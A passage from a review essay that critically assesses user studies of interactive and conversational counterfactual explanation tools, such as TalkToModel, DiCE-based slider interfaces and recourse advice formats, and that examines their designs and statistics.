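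The other way hides the readings and shows each heartbeat as a dot on a flat map. A method called UMAP makes the map, placing similar heartbeats near each other. It also works roughly in reverse, building a heartbeat for any spot on the map. The background colour shows what the model would predict at each spot. A user can drag a dot over a colour border, and the program builds the matching heartbeat and runs the model on it. Distance on the map replaces a distance formula, and the existing data determine which changes count as sensible.

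Schlegel and colleagues add two more maps, one based on the activity inside the neural network and one on which readings influenced its prediction. Because UMAP alone cannot turn a spot on these maps into a heartbeat, the program adjusts a heartbeat step by step until the network's response matches that spot. Like other gradient searches, the search can get stuck, and the user may have to drag the dot well past the border before the prediction changes.

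The map is least reliable where data are scarce. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that heartbeats built near its edges are likely to be implausible, and that results can vary because UMAP involves chance. Of the 500 training examples, 469 belong to two of the five heartbeat classes, and only two belong to the rarest. Two examples are hardly enough to establish what a plausible heartbeat of that class looks like. The model's 89% accuracy is little reassurance either, because a model that recognised only the two common classes would score about 94% on data with the training set's mix.

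Schlegel and colleagues write in their abstract that the work demonstrates significant improvements in user understanding. But the study only demonstrates the tool on this one dataset, and nobody other than the developers used it. The demonstration shows that dragging a dot can produce heartbeats with a different prediction. It is still unknown whether a cardiologist would accept those heartbeats or learn anything from them.

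### Asking a language model what would change its answer

A user can simply ask a language model what would have changed its answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested this with seven models on six datasets. The researchers asked each model to rewrite a question so that its own answer would change to a specified one, then ran the model on the rewritten question. Nearly all the models could produce a rewrite, but in many cases the new answer was not the one specified. The success rate was especially low on mathematics problems.

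The result also changed considerably if the model's original answer or the rewriting instruction was still in the conversation when it answered the rewritten question. Testing a counterfactual in the chat that produced it may therefore give a different result from testing it in a new chat. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and current ones are far more capable, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Counterfactuals still need to be checked, because a model's description of its own behaviour is a prediction that may be wrong.

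*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this check to judge explanations. A second model reads the first model's explanation and predicts how the first will answer a changed question. The explanation is judged by how well it helps the second model predict correctly. The instructions warn the second model not to assume that the first will answer correctly, even when a question looks simple, because the first model makes mistakes on these questions. This method resembles the simple program that Mothilal and colleagues used to judge DiCE's counterfactuals, and neither shows how much a human reader would learn.

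### TalkToModel: turning a question into a run of the model

A language model can also serve as the front end for a different model. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced TalkToModel, which works on ordinary tables. Its language model only translates the user's question into a short program. For example, a user might ask what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body-mass index rose by 10. The program selects those patients, changes the value, runs the diabetes model and puts the results into a prewritten sentence. Here, the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user asks how to flip a prediction, the program calls DiCE.

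The numbers therefore come from running the model rather than being generated by a language model. The weak point is translating the user's question into a program. Slack and colleagues tested this on questions that crowd workers had reworded. Their best version produced exactly the intended program for 64% to 77% of the questions, depending on the dataset. For kinds of question its training had not covered, the figure fell to 24% to 51%. A wrong program can still run, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question.

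The TalkToModel user study compared the tool with a conventional dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, almost all with no machine-learning training, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with one tool and five similar ones with the other, in random order. They could also choose "could not determine".

| Measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
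|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Health workers: correct, among all questions | 49% | 79% |
| Trained group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Trained group: correct, among those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Trained group: correct, among all questions | 46% | 94% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

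(The rows for all questions multiply the two rows above them.)

This is the strongest evidence in favour of conversation, because it compares users' performance with two tools. But only one in each set of five questions was a what-if question, such as how likely a patient would be to have diabetes if she lowered her body-mass index by five. None asked what would flip a prediction, and the reported accuracy combines all five questions. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on questions about which features mattered most for one patient, which required opening the right tab, selecting the patient and sorting a list.

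The survey format also favoured TalkToModel because it supplied the questions, which a doctor with a real patient would have to think of. Participants could type a question into TalkToModel almost exactly as the survey worded it and copy the answer, whereas with the dashboard they had to work out where to look.

Ratings did not always match performance. Among the health workers, 82% found the conversation easier than the dashboard and 73% said they would be more likely to use it. In the trained group, 85% found it easier but only 54% would be more likely to use it, even though they correctly answered every question they completed with it. They were also about equally confident in their answers with both tools, despite being wrong much more often with the dashboard. One said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

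### "Show Me How": counterfactuals as health advice

TalkToModel reports numbers in fixed sentences. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gave the language model more freedom, because a counterfactual on its own can be impractical or even harmful. In the paper's example, an algorithm advises an 80-year-old with a heart condition to take up intensive running.

Their chatbot explains a model that predicts a person's risk of heart disease. DiCE generates counterfactuals by varying only features that a patient could change. Hand-written rules are meant to catch suggestions that make no medical sense, such as exercising less. ViCE showed such suggestions as arrows without flagging them. GPT-4 Turbo then turns the result into step-by-step advice with reasons, and a language model checks whether the advice is practical for the patient. The user can say that a step is impossible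 and ask for another.

This addresses some of the faults in earlier tools, but it also moves the advice away from what the program has tested. The risk model can confirm that a lower body-mass index would reduce the predicted risk, but not that a particular walking plan would lower the index. Language-model output describing the plan as practical does not test it either. Users could check the numerical part of the advice themselves by changing a patient's values in a panel beside the chat and watching the risk score.

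Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 34 adults, mainly from online heart-disease groups and a Pilates studio. Twenty had used chatbots before and 14 had little or no experience with them. Their average age was 28. They took the part of sample patients and completed three tasks:

| Task | Completed successfully | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the risk is high | 28 of 34 | 2 minutes |
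| Find out how to lower it | 32 of 34 | 3 minutes |
| Find the effect of a given change | 30 of 34 | 2 minutes |

Participants with chatbot experience scored about 19% higher than novices, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). They also rated their own understanding higher, while novices reported slightly more trust, but both differences could be due to chance.

Novices were less likely than experienced users to check the chatbot's recommendations, which may be a reason for concern. In the logs, about 29% of novices (roughly 4 of 14) opened the visual panel to check them, compared with 65% of experienced users (roughly 13 of 20). Novices tended to thank the chatbot and stop, while experienced users asked follow-up questions, and one of them tested it by asking about ballpoint pens. One participant trusted the application because they "did not notice anything that could lead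 me to mistrust it". Bhattacharya and colleagues found no false or harmful advice in the conversations, so the study can't show whether novices would have followed such advice.

The success rates show that most people could get an answer from the chatbot, but not whether it helped them, because no group received the same counterfactuals without it. Bhattacharya and colleagues leave this comparison to later work. The participants were not asking about their own risk, and nobody tried to carry out the advice.

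### Does conversation save the user work?

The usual argument for conversation is that a dashboard makes people translate their question into the right tab, menu and slider, and that ordinary language removes this step. TalkToModel's shorter times support the argument for questions that someone has already put into words. In "Show Me How", participants reported little mental effort or frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, but without another interface to compare, the low figures could reflect easy tasks. (The next section turns to experiments that measured the workload of sliders.)

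Users of a conversational tool also have to know what to ask. Four people who tried an early version of Bhattacharya and colleagues' chatbot had trouble starting, so the developers added suggested questions. Only 4 of the 34 participants in the main study used the suggestions, perhaps because the tasks already told them what to find out. People with chatbot experience had an advantage, which suggests that asking good questions is a skill.

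The largest comparison, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), had 306 people judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. Both the dashboard and the conversational interface let them edit an applicant's details and see the new prediction, or ask for the smallest change that would flip it. The conversational interface improved understanding and trust only a little. With either interface, people followed the advice too readily when it was wrong, and a chatbot powered by a language model made this worse. He et al. suspect that exploring explanations made people feel they understood the system better than they did. An interface that takes less effort to use may therefore lead loan officers to make worse decisions.

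Two studies from 2026 compared a dashboard with a newer assistant that answers questions about models trained on tabular data. In *Explainability Assistant* (2026), three experts on energy use answered five questions with each interface. They got all 15 answers right with the assistant and 14 of 15 with the dashboard. Their ratings of the two interfaces differed much more than their accuracy, and all three gave the assistant the highest or nearly the highest marks for ease of use and for wanting to use it again.

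Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested a version for heart disease with five people from medicine and public health. Both interfaces used the same risk model, counterfactual method and what-if function. In the assistant, a language model reads the question, chooses which functions to run and writes a short note on what it is about to do. The program then runs the functions and displays their output through fixed templates. The language model never receives this output, so it cannot misreport it. It can still choose the wrong function, but the user sees the list of functions and can rephrase the question.

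The participants did not clearly prefer either interface. They found the assistant easier to start with and better at keeping the focus on one patient. The dashboard let them see that patient and the overall pattern together, and made it clearer which part was the risk model and which was the chat. All three participants who were interviewed wanted a single tool that combined both interfaces.

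## Experiments on understanding: does control over the tool help?

To find out which version of a tool teaches people more about a model, researchers need to give different versions to similar people and test what they learn, rather than ask which they prefer. They have rarely done this with interactive counterfactual tools. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), note that counterfactuals are the second most common method in a systematic review of explanation interfaces, *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), yet most such interfaces have never been tested in a controlled user study. User testing is also rare in research on the underlying methods. Warren, Keane and Byrne, in *Features of Explainability* (2022), cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which 21% included any user testing and about 7% tested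 the particular property their method was meant to have.

There is more evidence on interactive explanations in general, but it is mixed. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies of explainable AI (XAI) with human users. It found that interactive explanations seemed more useful to people and improved the joint performance of people and AI systems, but took longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. Mindlin, Robrecht and Cimiano add that researchers often judge these systems by how satisfied users are. The design guideline *Interactivity and Control* goes beyond this evidence in recommending what-if exploration and guided navigation as aids to comprehension.

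### More control usually means more information

Most experiments compare an interactive tool with a static page, and the two usually differ in more than interactivity. For example, the rejected applicant from the first section has an income of 4 and a debt of 2. A static page might show her that $15,000 more income would get the loan approved. With a tool that has locks, she could lock her income, search again and find that owing $10,000 less would also work. She would then know more about the model than someone who only read the page, but she could have learned the same thing from a page that printed both counterfactuals.

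A lender deciding what to build needs to know whether people learn from the extra information or from choosing what to look at. A longer letter might be enough if the information is what helps, but letting people choose requires a tool.

Studies of conversational explanations have the same problem. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) found that letting people talk about an explanation of a neural network significantly improved their comprehension. But a conversation also gives people answers that the original explanation did not contain, which could account for the gain.

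To separate the effect of choosing inputs from the effect of seeing the results, a study could record one person's session with a tool and show the recording to a second person. Both would see the same inputs and outputs, but only the first would have chosen the inputs. The study by Kölmel and colleagues came closer to this design than earlier studies of counterfactual tools, though it did not fully match it.

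### One search engine, three ways to set it

Kölmel and colleagues recruited 64 students of technical and engineering subjects, about half of them studying computer science. Most knew something about AI but little or nothing about explanation methods, and only five had heard of counterfactual explanations. All 64 followed a tutorial and correctly answered questions about it. The researchers excluded six other people who got at least one question wrong.

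The students then spent 30 minutes with a model whose features had no meaning. Each case had values for A, B, C, D and E, and the model predicted whether an outcome F was 0 or 1. A, B and C determined F, while D and E depended on each other but had no effect on F. The researchers used letters because people bring beliefs to a real task. Someone who expects income to matter for a loan may answer correctly without learning anything from the tool.

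The program offered ten cases, all with a predicted outcome of 0. Clicking a button produced ten counterfactuals from a modified version of DiCE, with a dash wherever a feature had not changed. Each feature had a slider that could make the search more or less willing to change it, or lock it altogether. The three groups differed in who set the sliders:

- In the fixed group, every slider stayed at its neutral setting and nobody could lock a feature.
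- In the randomised group, the program chose new settings at every click, with a 15% chance of locking each feature. Students could see the sliders but not move them.
- In the user-controlled group, students chose the settings themselves.

All participants could choose any case and request new counterfactuals as often as they liked. Kölmel and colleagues expected the randomised version to work best because it offered variety without requiring people to operate anything.

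| Measure (average) | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration: cases selected plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds spent on each case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Quiz score, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
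| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Students who controlled the settings explored twice as much as those in the fixed group, but they did not understand the model better. The quiz asked which features affected F, what the model would predict for new cases, and which change would flip a prediction. The small differences in quiz scores and satisfaction could easily be due to chance. The fixed and user-controlled groups differed in self-reported understanding, frustration and mental demand by more than chance would easily explain.

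### How much weight the null result can bear

With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Based on the averages and spreads that Kölmel and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better than fixed settings. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least on this task.

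Scores were fairly high in all the groups, which could hide a difference if the quiz was too easy. But students had two or three points left to gain, and they found it hard to predict the outcome for new cases. The fixed group averaged 1.41 on these questions. Kölmel and colleagues list three questions of this type and two about flipping a prediction, but the average on the flipping questions was 2.45, above the maximum of 2, so the two question counts are probably swapped. If so, the fixed group got 1.41 out of 2 on questions with two options each, where guessing would give 1.

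The groups had equal access to information but used it to different degrees. Students in the fixed group requested roughly one set of counterfactuals for each case they selected, compared with about 1.6 in the user-controlled group and 2.7 in the randomised group. The fixed group had little reason to search again. Their settings had not changed and the researchers had switched off the part of DiCE that rewards variety, so a second search would probably have returned much the same results.

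The user-controlled group scored no higher even though it saw more counterfactuals and chose the settings that produced them, which makes the result less favourable to user control. Comparing the user-controlled and randomised groups better isolates the effect of control, since both saw counterfactuals from varied settings and differed mainly in who chose the settings. Their scores were also almost equal.

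The fall in self-reported understanding is harder to interpret. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group had an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand a complicated system until they have to deal with its details. Using the sliders may have made the other students realize how much they did not know. A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the question, which asked whether students understood how "the application's algorithm" works. An application with adjustable sliders has more to understand than one without, and students could have been thinking of the search rather than the model.

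### Which way did the sliders go?

Part of the frustration may have come from this particular control. Kölmel and colleagues describe the sliders twice, once when they present the interface and once when they explain the calculation, and the descriptions conflict:

| Slider position | Description of the interface | Description of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Feature locked | Feature locked |
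| Just above −5 | Search very likely to change the feature | Search very unlikely to change it |
| +5 | Search very unlikely to change the feature | Search very likely to change it |

The second version makes sense as a scale because it runs from locked to free. In the first version, a student who moved a slider left would see the feature change more and more often, until it stopped changing at the last step.

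If the sliders really worked like that, it would explain the frustration. The problem would be worse if the tutorial described one direction and the program used the other, because students would then have seen the opposite of what they expected. But the tutorial and program may have matched, with the error only in the write-up, in which case the frustration needs another explanation.

The logs are consistent with the control being confusing, but don't prove it. Students in the user-controlled group locked features 33% of the time, compared with 14% in the randomised group. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as students simplifying the problem, since fewer changing features leave fewer possibilities to consider. But locking is also the only function that both descriptions explain the same way, and its effect is easy to see, so students who couldn't work out the rest of the scale would have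 had good reason to rely on it.

The randomised group saw the same sliders and was the least frustrated, which suggests that the frustration came from operating the sliders, not from seeing them. Repeating the experiment with a plain lock button, or with labels like GAM Coach's "easy" and "hard", would show how much of the frustration comes from user control in general rather than from sliders.

Sliders of this kind can also make it harder to see which features matter. A search for small changes normally leaves D and E alone, since changing them adds distance without affecting the prediction. A student in the fixed group would then quickly see from the dashes under D and E that these features do not matter. But if someone sets a slider so that changes in D add almost no distance, the search may change D even though it has no effect. On the question about which features mattered, the user-controlled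 group had the lowest average, 3.52 against 3.86 in the fixed group, but the difference could be due to chance. The randomised group also saw varied settings, and it averaged 3.95.

### Editing an applicant and watching the decision

An earlier experiment found a clear benefit from interactivity. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different team from the developers of DECE and LLM Analyzer, asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a master's programme. The algorithm was a linear model that used 15 attributes, such as grades and test scores, to sort applicants into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept.

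The researchers built four interfaces, each either interactive or static and either white-box or black-box. The interactive interfaces let people change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while the static ones let them browse a fixed set of profiles. The white-box interfaces had a bar chart showing how much each attribute contributed to the decision, while the black-box ones showed only the attributes and the decision. A fifth group got only a page of text listing the attributes.

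Participants then answered 12 questions and could earn up to $3 for correct answers. Some questions asked how the algorithm would classify an applicant or which change would help most. Others concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that participants could not fall back on the belief that, say, better grades must help. These averages follow from the regression results that Cheng and colleagues report:

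| Interface | Correct answers, out of 12 | Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added 2.06 correct answers, 0.51 points of self-reported understanding, and 4.75 minutes to the time users took. These figures are somewhat too high, because the regression behind them appears to count the text-only group among the static, black-box users, which lowers the baseline. Comparing each interactive interface directly with its static counterpart gives increases of 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers, about 0.4 points of self-reported understanding, and a little over four minutes. The improvement in quiz scores is still substantial,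 and it did not depend on people's education or technical knowledge. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from control, because the static interface was a weak comparison. In the black-box version, it showed 20 randomly chosen profiles, five for each decision. Two such applicants typically differ in many attributes, so comparing them reveals little about any one attribute. The group that saw these profiles scored only half a point higher than the text-only group, which could be chance. Users of the interactive version could change a single attribute and keep the other 14 the same. A static page could have shown such comparisons too, for instance by listing the decision for one applicant at several test scores.

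The white-box results support this reading. Adding the bar chart to the static interface raised people's average by 0.8 without giving them any more control. This gain from better information alone was nearly half as large as the gain from interactivity.

Two other explanations are possible. People with the interactive tool spent longer on the task, and some of what they learned may have come from the extra time. They may also have been able to look up answers during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues write that participants explored the interface and then completed the survey, but they also describe the time in the table as time spent using the interfaces to answer the questions. If the tool stayed open, someone with the interactive version could have entered a profile from the quiz and read off the decision. The score would then partly measure access to the model rather than understanding of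 it. That would be a different finding, but it would still matter in practice, because an applicant who can consult the tool has less need to remember how the model works.

### Better ratings without better performance

In two studies that Kölmel and colleagues summarise, interactivity improved people's opinions of the tools but not their decisions or understanding. Liu and colleagues (2021) gave people static and interactive versions of several kinds of explanation and measured how well they made decisions with an AI system. Even with interactive explanations, people did no better than the AI system alone, though for some models they rated its help more highly. Bove and colleagues (2022) tested an interface for an insurance model. Participants who had the interactive version were more satisfied but understood the model no better.

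In the insurance study, the interactive functions only ranked and displayed the relevant features. Users could not enter a new case and see what the model would do, so they saw much the same facts in a more convenient form. That may explain why satisfaction rose but understanding did not.

Even when explanations aren't interactive, people's ratings of them may not match how well people understand the system. Warren and colleagues showed 127 volunteers the decisions of an imaginary app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that a person would have been under the limit after three drinks instead of five. Others read causal explanations, such as that he was over the limit because he had drunk five. The rest were told only the result. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions for new people without seeing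 any explanations.

The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than the group told only the results, but no more accurately than the causal group. They were still more satisfied with their explanations than the causal group and trusted them more, so counterfactuals would have looked better if the study had relied on ratings alone. Participants also found explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, easier to follow than explanations about numbers, such as body weight, which are what sliders mostly control.

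Higher trust can be harmful if it is unwarranted. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* tested explanations in an automated investment adviser. Explanations based on the features behind a recommendation did not help people understand it or judge when to rely on it. Presenting the explanations as a dialogue increased trust in the recommendations, sometimes to the users' detriment.

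### More counterfactuals, and better ones

The information a tool shows may matter more than who operates it. According to Kölmel and colleagues, Bove and colleagues (2023) found that people who used several counterfactuals to make sense of a loan decision understood the model better than people who used only one. They also felt they understood it better and were more satisfied. This fits the example of the rejected applicant, who learned from a second counterfactual that debt mattered as well as income. The benefit came from the additional information, which a static page could also provide.

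Kölmel and colleagues also cite *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that counterfactuals work better when users can give feedback. In the study, players fed an imaginary alien leaves from five plants. Collecting each plant used up time from a limited budget, and only three of the plants determined whether the alien thrived. Players visited three planets and could earn five points on each.

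Players in two of the groups set ranges for the plants and, after a failed attempt, could press a help button to get a counterfactual within those ranges. One group's counterfactuals came from DiCE and the other's from UFCE, a method Suffian had developed with others. UFCE changes at most three features at a time and looks for features that carry information about one another. The third group had no help button.

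Of the 101 participants, 70 passed the quality checks. Both groups with counterfactuals were better at identifying the relevant plants than the group without them, and earned more points. The UFCE group earned more points than the DiCE group, although the two were about equally good at identifying the relevant plants.

The experiment provides good evidence that counterfactuals can help people learn an unfamiliar rule. But it does not test the value of feedback, because both groups that received counterfactuals could enter their own ranges. The comparison between UFCE and DiCE tests the search method. Testing feedback would have required a group that received counterfactuals but could not influence them.

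Players with DiCE changed the two irrelevant plants more often. Suffian and colleagues treat this as a poor strategy by the players, but DiCE's reward for variety may have contributed, since varied suggestions tend to involve more features. In the survey, UFCE scored significantly better on four of 16 questions, including whether the suggestions had taught people to choose a good diet and whether people felt safe relying on them. Three of the four had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, and with 16 comparisons one such result is likely by chance. The difference in points between the two methods is stronger evidence (p = 0.022 after a correction for multiple comparisons), though it comes from a study led by one of UFCE's developers.

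### Guided or free exploration

If user control demands so much effort, a tool could take over part of the work. Esfahani and colleagues built a guided interface that shows one plan at a time. The user rates the plan from "terrible" to "great", rates how hard each change would be, and either accepts the plan or asks for another. The program learns from these reactions and chooses the next plan partly by how much the user's answer would reveal about her preferences.

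Esfahani and colleagues compared this with a free interface modelled on GAM Coach. The free version showed several plans at once and let people set limits on any of the 31 features the researchers considered changeable, but it did not learn from their reactions. Twelve students used both versions in random order, each time playing a fictional person who had been refused a loan. They rated each version on six single-question scales after using it.

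None of the rating differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 12 participants. Their comments are more informative. One preferred the guided version because setting detailed preferences in the other "took too much time and confused me". Another found the free version more exciting "because I had more control over changing". Participants valued the freedom to try changes, but Esfahani and colleagues observe that none made elaborate use of it.

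They also found that people who spent longer with the free interface tended to rate it lower, while those who spent longer with the guided one tended to rate it higher. If this held up, it would mean that people accept effort when it seems productive. But the evidence is thin. One of the reported correlations is 2.6, which must be a misprint because a correlation cannot exceed 1. With 12 participants, only one of the other reported correlations is large enough to distinguish from chance, the 0.73 between time spent on the guided interface and how easy people found it.

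The two versions also ran different search algorithms, so people may have been reacting to the plans as well as to how the interface presented them. The experiment measured only opinions, not whether participants understood the model or whether the guided version found plans that suited them better.

Evidence from other kinds of explanation also supports limiting what users must control. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) gave 24 people interactive explanations of a computer-vision model while they identified birds. Interactivity helped them find relevant information quickly but created new difficulties, and the study recommends carefully chosen default views, independent controls, and a limited range of outputs. Bove's (2023) thesis on explanations for non-experts also lists the unguided design of an interface's functions as one of the problems that make explanations worse. Kölmel and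 colleagues recommend starting from sensible defaults, revealing further controls gradually, and telling users what each action can teach them. They also cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) in which people wanted some control over an algorithm but did not particularly want more.

### Why the results differ

The experiment that found a clear benefit and the one that found none gave people control over different things. Participants in the admissions study changed the input to the model. (Kölmel and colleagues describe that study's sliders as setting feature weights, but Cheng and colleagues' participants adjusted the applicant's attributes.) The students in Karlsruhe could only adjust a search, which then chose the inputs.

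For example, suppose the applicant can see her score, which the lender calculates as 2 × income − 3 × debt. Raising her income by one unit raises the score by two, and raising her debt by one unit lowers it by three. Each edit has an obvious meaning, and from the two together she learns everything about how the formula treats income and debt.

Search settings work less directly. Every counterfactual that only just secures approval satisfies the same equation:

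2 × income − 3 × debt = 5

With one setting, the search might return an income of 5.5 and a debt of 2. With another, it might return an income of 4 and a debt of 1. These two points determine the whole line and show that one unit of debt counts as much as one and a half units of income. Moving the sliders again would produce more points on the same line, which would look like new information but add nothing, and she would have to work out for herself why the answer had changed.

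The model in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment was similar but a little more complicated. The researchers created F by adding and subtracting A, B and C, with some random noise, and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict it. A handful of varied counterfactuals would nearly be enough to locate the boundary between the two outcomes, and the fixed version supplied ten for each of ten cases. The students who explored twice as much were probably seeing the same boundary repeatedly. A model with 30 features that act in combination, such as the neural network in which low debt helps only people with steady jobs, would leave far more to discover. Control over the search might then help, though the extra sliders would also make searching more tiring.

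The comparison groups differed too. Kölmel and colleagues gave theirs the same search engine and as many counterfactuals as they wanted, while Cheng and colleagues gave theirs 20 unrelated profiles. Both results are compatible with the idea that people learn from seeing how the output responds to informative changes, and that control helps when it lets them see changes they otherwise would not. This idea also fits the findings that several counterfactuals helped more than one and that a display that only re-sorts the features did not help. It remains a conjecture, because no experiment here has varied the type of control and the amount of information separately. A direct test would use one model, let some people edit inputs and others adjust a search, and show a recording of each person's session to a partner.

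Such a test would still leave out the best reason for giving applicants control, which is that they can tell the tool about circumstances missing from its data, as Eve does in the GAM Coach example. The students in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment could not do this, because features named B and C had no connection to their own circumstances. They had no reason to lock a feature except to see what would happen, and finding a plan they could carry out would not have improved their scores on a quiz about the model.

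## Experiments on choices: do counterfactuals lead to better plans?

A person can score well on a quiz about a model and still choose a poor plan to change its decision. Most research on recourse assumes that a counterfactual is the right starting point for such a plan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes counterfactuals as almost the only method in use for recommending recourse. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this assumption by comparing counterfactuals with reason codes, which lenders already use. In their task, the model had no information about something that mattered a great deal to the applicant.

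Participants in these experiments saw static explanations and could not edit a value, lock a feature or ask for another suggestion. The experiments therefore tested the advice that interactive tools give, not the tools themselves.

### Advising a rejected intern

Participants came from Prolific, an online marketplace for research volunteers. They played career counsellors for college students whom an employer had rejected for a paid internship. Each student's résumé rated four skills from zero to five stars. A hidden model multiplied the four ratings by weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, added the results and compared the total with a threshold.

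The counsellor saw the résumé, an explanation presented as the hiring manager's feedback, and a timetable of courses for the next three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill, and a plan could include up to four courses. The plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and could be evicted. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, one cent for one that took three, and nothing for a plan that failed.

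Neither the model nor the program that produced the explanations used the timetable. Seven combinations of courses would get a student accepted. In some tasks the timetable fitted the advice, and the student could finish any of the seven combinations in two semesters. In others it conflicted with the advice, so the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, and only one of the seven took two. The conflicting timetables also made the reason codes harder to use, because the first semester had no course for the most important skill.

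The counterfactual showed an improved résumé that the employer would have accepted. The reason codes listed three skills in order of importance, with no targets. Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments, each comparing reason codes with one other format, and every participant used both formats:

| Experiment and format | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts | Preferred by |
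|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1: Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2: Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2: Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3: Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3: Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

The semester figures cover only plans that succeeded. The analyses exclude people who failed an attention check, leaving 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third.

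### One counterfactual against a ranked list

Upadhyay and colleagues expected the counterfactual to get more students accepted, since it gives a résumé that is certain to work. In Experiment 1, however, the acceptance rates differed by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The counterfactual led to slightly faster plans when the timetable fitted the advice, but much slower ones when the two conflicted.

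A successful plan took either two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 with counterfactuals means that about 90% of the successful plans took three, compared with about 47% with reason codes. When failures are included, roughly 41% of the students with conflicting timetables got the internship in two semesters if their counsellor had reason codes, compared with at most 10% if the counsellor had a counterfactual.

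Participants had some warning of the problem. Before the real tasks they practised on conflicting timetables, and the program prompted them to try again if their plan took three semesters.

### Why people took the slow route

A hypothetical example shows what each format leaves out. A student is 2.1 points short, and the skills, in order of weight, are A, B, C and D. The timetable offers one course in A in the second semester and another in the third. The other skills each have one course every semester.

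| Plan | Points gained | Finished in |
|---|---|---|
| Two courses in A, one in B | 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 | Semester 3 |
| One course in A, two in B, one in C | 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.1 | Semester 2 |

A counterfactual search would return the first plan, which needs fewer courses. It would not show that the second plan exists, or that a course in B is worth more than one in C. The reason codes would list "A, B, C". A counsellor who sees that A is not available early can reach the faster plan by moving down the list, taking extra courses in B and adding one in C. Many participants with reason codes said they did this, picking the top three skills and taking the most courses in the second skill.

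After the last task, participants wrote down how they had chosen their courses. Most of those shown a counterfactual had followed it closely, and they mentioned time less often than those shown reason codes. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that showing a route to acceptance draws attention away from the student's other needs.

The comments fit this explanation, but they also fit caution. The counterfactual was certain to work, and any other plan might fail. With these bonuses, another plan was worth the risk on average if its chance of success was above one in five, but a counsellor might reasonably care more about getting the student a job than about four cents. Printing "this route takes three semesters" beside the counterfactual would help separate the two explanations, because people who had overlooked the delay would change their plans and cautious people would not.

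Following the counterfactual always worked, so the 21.5% of plans that failed must have come from people who departed from it or misapplied it. Some departed from it to save time and had to guess which substitutions were safe. A few assumed that the skill with the largest suggested increase was the most important, but a counterfactual does not show which skill matters most.

Counterfactuals make people follow advice too readily in some settings but not in others. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lee and Chew in which clinicians and lay people relied less on wrong AI assessments when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. In a 2022 study by Yacoby and colleagues, judges first misunderstood counterfactuals about a defendant's risk score and then ignored them. In both studies the reader was judging someone else's case and could use the counterfactual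 to question the model, whereas a rejected applicant reads it as an instruction.

### Adding bars, or a second counterfactual

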